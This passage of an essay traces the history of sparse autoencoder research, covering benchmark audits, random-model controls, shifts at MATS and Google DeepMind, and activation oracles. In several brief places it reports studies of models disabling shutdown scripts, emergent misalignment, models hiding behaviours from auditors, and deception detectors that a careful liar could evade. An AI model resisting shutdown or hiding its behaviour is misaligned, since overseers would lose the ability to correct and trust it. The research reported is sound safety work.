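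The field did make some progress. Every newer design beat the original ReLU SAE on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the smaller model representing the tested concepts less well.

This problem also arose in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), from the same month. The paper proposes a short extra round of training that makes the model predict text better when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, this also substantially improved scores on sparse probing and RAVEL. For TopK-type SAEs, scores on SCR and TPP went up while those on RAVEL and unlearning went down, so it was hard to say whether the SAEs had improved.

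### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin audited SAEBench in May 2026, with support from MATS. He argued that small improvements to SAEs can accumulate only if the tests can detect them. Otherwise researchers adopt changes that only seem to help because the score is noisy, and they miss real improvements.

In one of his three tests, he scored the same SAE five times with different random choices. Scores for the best version of sparse probing varied by about 0.2% of their average, but TPP scores varied by 23% with 50 latents removed. He also tracked scores during training, which should improve an SAE. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell, as though training made the SAE worse.

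The remaining test used artificial data in which the right answers are known. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), generates activations by adding together a few of 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. (Garriga-Alonso is agarriga, the defender of SAEs.) The data imitates some features of language, so a direction standing for "dog", for instance, can be active only if the one for "animal" is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and also built a perfect one by hand from the true directions. The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. At its usual setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had found the true directions.

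Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs had done best on five metrics, including these two, so the case for them now depends more on the other three. The mixed result for the extra training round also looks worse, because the gains for TopK-type SAEs were on SCR and TPP.

The other metrics were better but still poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each three times from different starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On single-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training, so a researcher who trained each variant only once could have published a lucky result as an improvement.

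Chanin ran the training tests on only one language model, and he couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability on artificial data. He thinks better benchmarks are possible. The most reliable metric he found uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had collected to compare SAEs with probes.

Tests on artificial data haven't settled which design is best either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true directions best of the five designs they tried, even though they reconstructed poorly. No design was perfect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran four designs on the same benchmark in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Matryoshka came last in their tests, and TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had left out, came first. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training settings, which may explain the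 disagreement. Even so, after two years of design papers, a newcomer couldn't simply look up which SAE to use.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A good test of an interpretability method is to apply it where there is nothing to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of a similar size, which erased everything the model had learned. Then they trained SAEs on the randomized models and had a language model describe the latents.

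In many settings, especially with the largest model, the descriptions predicted the latents' activity about as well as they did for trained models. They did barely better than chance in a further control, where the team gave the model random noise instead of a consistent vector for each token. The metrics therefore respond to some structure, but it need not come from anything the model has learned.

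It may come from the text. A scrambled model still receives a different vector for each token, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular word. In the scrambled models, latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The usual scores did not reflect this difference.

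Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs learn something extra from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing extra. They also replaced the paper's earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, with a more modest one.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and scrambled the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But TopK found 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

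TopK did far better when every direction was equally common, finding 99.9%. But the team had set it to keep 20 latents, the true average number of active directions, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. In a different synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK found 98.4% of the directions when it kept 20 latents but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

For the test on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part fixed at its random starting values or kept close to them. In a frozen decoder, the directions never change. In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when latents are active never change. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The table shows the results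 for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents.

| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. On sparse probing, guessing scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer without an SAE, by probing a similarly small number of entries in the model's own activations. An SAE can therefore get most of a trained SAE's score on this metric without learning a good dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance.

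The claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is a little overstated. Across three model layers, two designs and several random versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variation explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each random version also freezes only half of the SAE and trains the other half.

The soft-frozen decoder, which does best, is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every concept is almost perpendicular to a given random start, so a latent can move considerably towards whichever concept is most useful. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, variation explained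 fell to 0.69 and sparse probing to 0.64. But RAVEL fell only to 0.68, so the worry about that metric remains.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which seems right. But a metric that barely distinguishes a trained SAE from a half-random one can hardly be trusted to rank two trained SAEs with slightly different designs, and much of the boom's output consisted of such rankings.

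### Whether there is one right dictionary

The hope of listing all of a model's concepts assumes that there is one correct list, and that training finds it. If so, two SAEs trained on the same data should end up with much the same latents even if their weights start from different random values. (Researchers call the number that determines those values the seed.)

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each latent in one SAE with its closest match in another. They counted a latent as shared if the pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a fairly large open model, only 30% were shared. With 32,000 latents on a small Pythia model, 42% were. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other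 eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses many interpretable concepts.

Two popular changes had made this worse. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents with each other, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than the older ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity. Researchers had adopted TopK because it reconstructs activations better.

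In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, working with Bussmann, Bloom, Sharkey, Nanda and others, looked for the correct list of basic concepts by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller SAE's performance, so its dictionary had been incomplete. The team then trained a new SAE on the directions in an existing SAE's dictionary and found that many latents split into combinations of simpler ones. A latent for pigs might break down into "mammal" and "farm". Small dictionaries leave concepts out and large ones contain compounds, so neither gives the correct list.

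Both groups still saw a use for SAEs. Leask and his colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, without claiming that the model itself divides it that way.

Later work makes the disagreement between seeds look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a typical latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The latents that almost never reappeared mattered much less than the reliable ones, since removing four times as many of them did less harm to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their descriptions were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning fragments of words, compared with 11% for the reliable latents.

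Taken together, the unreliable latents covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, which suggests they weren't just noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. The team also pooled latents from several SAEs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most, and trained it briefly. This dictionary had far more reliable latents than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well.

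This is a real improvement, and it required noticing the problem first. However, it helps least with rare concepts. The unreliable latents were active less than half as often as the reliable ones, and the directions that Korznikov's SAEs missed were also mostly uncommon. A latent that hardly affects average predictions could still indicate when a model is deceiving someone.

### Who ran the checks, and when

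Newcomers and their mentors wrote many of the papers that exposed these problems.

| Finding or test | Published | Where the work came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature absorption | September 2024 | LASR |
| SAEs on random models | January 2025 | University of Bristol |
| Different seeds, different latents | January 2025 | EleutherAI, an open research group |
| No canonical units | February 2025 | MATS fellows and mentors, among others |
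| SAEBench | March 2025 | MATS |
| Partly random SAEs | February 2026 | HSE University and other institutes |
| SynthSAEBench | February 2026 | MATS |
| Audit of SAEBench | May 2026 | MATS |

MATS lists Chanin as the fellow behind *SynthSAEBench*, and the comparison of SAEs with probes on 113 datasets was also a MATS project. Bussmann and Leask helped cast doubt on the idea of a complete list of concepts soon after designing one of the most popular SAEs. This work counts against the idea that the newcomers only wanted an easy metric to improve. A group's early mistakes are less worrying if some of its members are willing to show that its methods don't work.

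Some of the criticism also depended on earlier work. SAEBench needed several designs to compare, and Chanin needed an existing benchmark to audit. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs with a free library by Marks, Karvonen and another researcher, and scored them partly with SAEBench.

Other checks needed little work or compute. Testing for seed dependence requires training the same SAE twice. Freezing the decoder is a small change to the code, and each of Korznikov's SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU. Researchers also had reason to be suspicious from the start, since mathematicians had shown between 2012 and 2015 that a dictionary can reconstruct data well without being the one that generated it.

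Early researchers did run several of these checks, and SAEs passed. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores differed between a trained model and a random one. That model had only one layer, and Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in small models than in large ones. In the 2024 study of chess models, Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training with two different seeds gave similar results, and Paulo and Belrose cite it as one of two earlier studies in which more than 90% of latents were shared. Those SAEs were smaller and used the ReLU design. In an interim report from December 2022, Sharkey and colleagues recovered known directions from artificial data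 almost perfectly, but their dictionaries were much smaller relative to the size of the activations.

The field then moved to larger models, larger dictionaries and TopK, and was slow to repeat the checks. A seed test in late 2023 would probably have come out well, because researchers were still using ReLU SAEs. TopK became popular for language models in mid-2024, so Paulo and Belrose's seed test was only about half a year late. The delay in testing partly random SAEs is much harder to excuse. Researchers already had reconstruction error and automated interpretability scores in the autumn of 2023, and could have compared a trained dictionary with a frozen one in the first weeks of the boom, but that comparison took 28 months to appear.

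These researchers found many of their own errors, but they wasted effort by running the controls late. Their papers produced useful software and solid knowledge about how SAEs fail. They established much less about which design is better, though a large share of them were meant to show this. A sensible program could have had the same newcomers run the controls first, and many of the later design papers would then have needed a better measure of success or a different topic.

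Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions alongside it. At 12 hours each, the three would add about a day and a half of training on a single GPU.

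## How mentors, programs and laboratories changed course

When many researchers take up a method and it is tested late, they lose much less if they act on the results quickly and move on within two years rather than ten. The first attempt to pull back from SAEs came before most of the negative results.

### MATS changes its mix of mentors

By May 2024, about two months after the main phase of its winter program ended, MATS had announced that it would give mechanistic interpretability a smaller share of the next program. Rocket and colleagues wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the program would still be useful if some lines of research came to nothing. They were not reacting to evidence against SAEs. They planned to shift places towards evaluations, oversight and AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to).

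MATS could do this without changing any mentor's mind, because it selects its mentors again for each program. Only seven of the 23 mentors it listed that winter had mentored for MATS before.

The next cohort shows no clear sign of the change. By the rough count given earlier, 14 of the 31 papers from summer 2024 (45%) were about mechanistic interpretability, compared with 37% of the talks the previous winter. Talks and papers aren't really comparable, since interpretability projects may be more likely to end in a paper, but interpretability's share can't have fallen far.

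A program also needs mentors in the topics it wants to move towards. One commenter on the retrospective thought MATS was too slow to take up AI policy, and pointed out that the ERA fellowship was giving two thirds of its places to governance. MATS replied that it had approached 25 governance and policy researchers for upcoming programs, and that seven more had expressed interest in mentoring.

The larger change came with the cohort of January to March 2025. MATS set up an independent advisory board to help select mentors, and deliberately cut the share of interpretability in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. It accepted about 40 of the 87 people who applied to be mentors. Of the first 13 papers that MATS lists for this cohort, none is about SAEs and four are about whether people can rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

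### A newcomer who left early

Some newcomers changed course without prompting from a program or mentor. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) describes joining the "SAE bandwagon" and then leaving it. The essay appeared on 30 December 2024, before Nanda or Google DeepMind had announced any change.

At a hackathon, Tan built a tool for displaying circuits made of SAE latents. He then joined Nanda's training phase for the summer 2024 program and worked with another trainee on extending the approach. Afterward, he thought existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He later looked for the circuit that makes a small Gemma model refuse requests, and mostly found nothing interesting.

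Tan admits that these results weren't very good and hardly affected his views on the specific questions. He left for other reasons. He wanted to know about models' goals and beliefs, felt that the field cared too much about proving that some method was valid, and didn't enjoy working on methods. He found it hard to leave because everyone else seemed to be getting more optimistic, and he thought new designs such as Matryoshka SAEs might soon make the field much more interesting.

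In January 2025 he started at MATS under Owain Evans, whose research he admired because it studied how models behave without relying on a theory of their internals. On 24 February, Tan, Evans and six others published the paper that introduced emergent misalignment. They had trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it also began to give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. Interpretability researchers soon began studying emergent misalignment, including a team at OpenAI that used SAEs.

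Tan was unusually successful, and others may have started the project before he arrived. But his case shows that a newcomer with no laboratory to reorganize or thesis to finish could change direction within weeks.

### Nanda and Google DeepMind

Nanda's own change of view took longer to reach newcomers. According to his MATS profile, he has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a network almost completely. In February 2025, he told applicants to his summer program that he had become less excited about SAEs and didn't expect them to be a silver bullet. He would still supervise SAE projects, preferably ones that measured or fixed a basic flaw, but he put reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, at the top of his list.

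In March 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. The team had reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. Its test on harmful requests was disappointing, but Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They gave several other reasons:

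- Other groups had found that SAEs did badly at probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model.
- Most of the clear successes were on niche or contrived tasks.
- Latents had persistent flaws, such as failing to respond to examples of their own concept.
- The field's large investment made most sense if SAEs could transform the rest of interpretability, and this now looked unlikely.

The last reason is about how many people should work on SAEs, not whether anyone should. Smith and colleagues said they would keep using SAEs and might resume research on them if somebody made progress on the main flaws. They planned to study reasoning models, models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and how training changes a model.

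Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) overstated the announcement in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reporting that Google DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability itself. Nanda still helped supervise an SAE project that August, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which used SAEs to compare, group and search collections of text. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, however, he said mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

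### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team drew on its experience to advise researchers to start from a "North Star", a goal that would help make very advanced AI safe, and then pick a "proxy task" that they can test on today's models. A proxy task is a downstream task chosen to track a safety goal, unlike a proxy metric such as reconstruction error. The team recommends choosing a different task if success at the first wouldn't convince researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

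One of the team's examples is a MATS project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. They wanted to control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from the training data. For the proxy task, they used data in which every example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

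The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one of its own studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a simulated computer, and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added a statement that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They never had to examine its activations. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the added statement.)

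Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests they check after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, whether they have found anything that a proxy task can confirm. The team thinks its own SAE work would have gone much faster this way. Nanda said in a talk that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores helped with anything.

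Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought anyone could have foreseen the outcome. He had left interpretability out of an earlier list of important safety problems because he was sceptical of it. Tan commented that he had felt much the same a year earlier but had struggled to make the case concrete.

### The objection that the field has given up

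The most discussed reply came from Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He thinks asking for a path to impact in advance steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had the theories.

Ngo's larger complaint was that whole areas of AI safety are "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". His examples, mostly from outside interpretability, included evaluations, alarming demonstrations and policy proposals. He later distinguished three kinds of work. Some people no longer try to make models more aligned and mainly produce evidence for politicians and company leaders. Others use engineering to reduce particular problems. A third group looks for scientific principles that would let people know in advance that a solution will work.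 He saw ambitious interpretability as science. Pragmatic interpretability aims to be engineering, but he worried that it might end up mostly producing evidence for politicians.

For instance, a method that stops a model from noticing tests could help make models safer, or it could merely produce more convincing reports about how unsafe they are.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March announcement, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements. He listed several methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, though nobody could be sure beforehand. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but only if people "get lucky" in a way he'd rather not depend on.

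They disagree about how hard alignment is, and the history of SAEs can't settle that. But Ngo's objection complicates the streetlight critique. He named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him, so he would probably think a newcomer who left it for evaluations had made a worse choice. Still, the SAE boom is weak support for doing science without practical tests. The field had also neglected the basic controls that any science needs, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with their partly random SAEs.

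### What newcomers took up in 2026

The newest projects by MATS fellows are much more varied than those from the boom. Of the 20 most recent on MATS's research page, none is mainly about SAEs, and only about three are mainly about how models work internally. Several involve training models with hidden flaws and then trying to expose the flaws. Others test whether AI agents notice when someone has tampered with their actions, or whether power meters could reveal secret AI training in a data centre.

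One of the projects, AuditBench, continues the search for practical uses of interpretability. It consists of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as political loyalties, that they don't admit to when asked. An AI investigator tries to discover each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that use only the model's answers.

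Applicants are still very interested in interpretability. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of applications for MATS's summer 2026 program, sorted the empirical research streams by topic. (A stream is a mentor or group of mentors that fellows apply to.)

| Topic | Streams | Applicants | Applicants ranked by at least one stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 6.8% |
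| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the fewest streams of the three and the most applicants per stream, even though the analysis leaves out Nanda, who selects his fellows separately. This suggests that newcomers moved away from interpretability partly because MATS offered fewer places in it. But people could apply to several topics, so the figures don't show which one they wanted most.

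A single enthusiastic mentor also has less influence over the whole MATS cohort than before. The program had roughly three fellows per mentor in the winter of 2023–24, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

### Turning activations into text

Using language models to describe activations in words is probably the closest thing to a new SAE. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. In one test described in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle identified the secret word in a guessing game from the activations of a model that gave hints but never said the word. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a version that needs no questions.

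A natural language autoencoder has the same basic structure as an SAE, but uses English instead of a dictionary of latents. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. A second, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation. Training makes the average of this error small:

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training was unstable at first, so both models begin by learning from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

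Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the verbalizer's text is true. Suppose the original passage is about Lyon and the verbalizer writes "Paris". If the reconstructor has learned to turn "Paris" into an activation close to the original, the error is small and training does little to correct the mistake. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions do contain false claims about the model's input, and that these don't become rarer with training. A newcomer who sets out to lower reconstruction error could repeat the mistake of the SAE boom.

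So far, though, people have tested the new methods much sooner. About three months after activation oracles appeared, MATS fellows supervised by Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan tried them on safety problems and published *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. The later conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles made things up when pressed for details. The simple explanation for many apparent successes is that an oracle can recover and paraphrase the words near an activation without detecting anything the model had left unstated.

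Another MATS team tried to fix these problems. *Building better activation oracles* describes the team's improvements in capability as marginal, but the team also released a set of tests for others to use. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that some oracles become unable to name a particular concept even though it is still present in their own activations, and that they are usually confident when they fail.

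At least eight follow-up studies on activation oracles or natural language autoencoders appeared between March and October 2026. Some, such as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), extend the methods, and at least four mainly test or criticize them. The new topic is busy but doesn't dominate the way SAEs did, and none of the 20 newest MATS projects is mainly about it. Training a natural language autoencoder takes two copies of the model under study, so it is a much less convenient first project than a small SAE.

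### Why some groups moved faster

The table counts from the publication of *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023.

| Group | Change | Months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | Planned a smaller share for mechanistic interpretability | About 7 |
| MATS | Started a rebalanced cohort | 15 |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Gave SAE research lower priority | 17 |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Gave priority to safety work with a quicker payoff | 38 |
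| Universities | No general retreat from SAEs by October 2026 | More than 36 |

MATS needed the least evidence to change course, since it only had to decide that one topic was taking up too many places. Google DeepMind's team had to decide whether its own research was working, but it was small and had set itself a clear test. Anthropic had less reason to move away from sparse autoencoders, because it kept finding uses for their latents when it audited its models.

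Universities can't replace their supervisors every six months, and a doctoral student who chose SAEs in 2024 may have built a thesis around them. Conferences add a further delay, so published papers lag well behind current work even for someone who changed direction early. According to ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, Nanda's papers at a leading conference in 2026 include studies of emergent misalignment and of models that recognize tests, topics that his team and fellows had taken up in 2025.

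Many academics also have different goals. A linguist who wants to know how models represent grammar has little reason to stop using SAEs because of Google DeepMind's results. Continued university research is therefore a sign of slow correction only where people justify the work by its benefits for safety. University newcomers do hear the warnings. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a set of notes based on Nanda's writing and conversations with Yale professors, calls the field young and accessible but warns of "a lot of slop".

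For a rough estimate of the work lost to the delay, suppose 50 people were working full-time on SAEs, the low end of Shallow Review's estimate for 2025, and half of them would have left after a result like Google DeepMind's. Getting that result nine months earlier would have freed about 19 person-years for other work, or about one and a half times what the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24 put in during their ten weeks. That is a substantial loss for such a small field, but it doesn't amount to losing a generation of researchers.

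### Whether the light has only moved

Proxy tasks are a good answer to the complaint that SAE research had weak evidence, because a researcher who has to beat prompting and probes at detecting deception can't get far by lowering reconstruction error. Proxy tasks are a weaker answer to Wentworth's complaint that researchers avoid the hard problems. Nanda chooses only problems that people can study on today's models, which does mean searching under the streetlight. He argues that researchers can now study more problems this way than before. Until 2025, for example, they had hardly any models that changed their behaviour because they recognized a test.

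One commenter on the December 2025 post defended this kind of search in general, arguing that people should look under the lamp first because they will find the keys faster if they are there, even if the keys are no more likely to be there than elsewhere. This is sensible as long as people remember to look elsewhere afterwards. The two-week limit could make that harder, since a problem like the one Carol turned away from in Wentworth's story may show no progress for months. The team replies that researchers can try a new approach to the same problem every two weeks.

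Success at a proxy task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector would do well on a test full of such cases but miss a more careful liar. Another commenter gave the example of starting a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting the model continue. This works well on current models, but a more capable one may recognise the trick, so the commenter suggested testing it on models that researchers have taught about it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen score improves. That objection seems too strong for monitors, which are meant to catch bad behaviour, but it is a fair warning to anyone trying to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

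Some problems have no good proxy task in today's models, and Google DeepMind usually advises waiting until one exists. It gives the example of detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. Waiting avoids wasted work on the wrong kind of model, but it leaves less time to find a solution.
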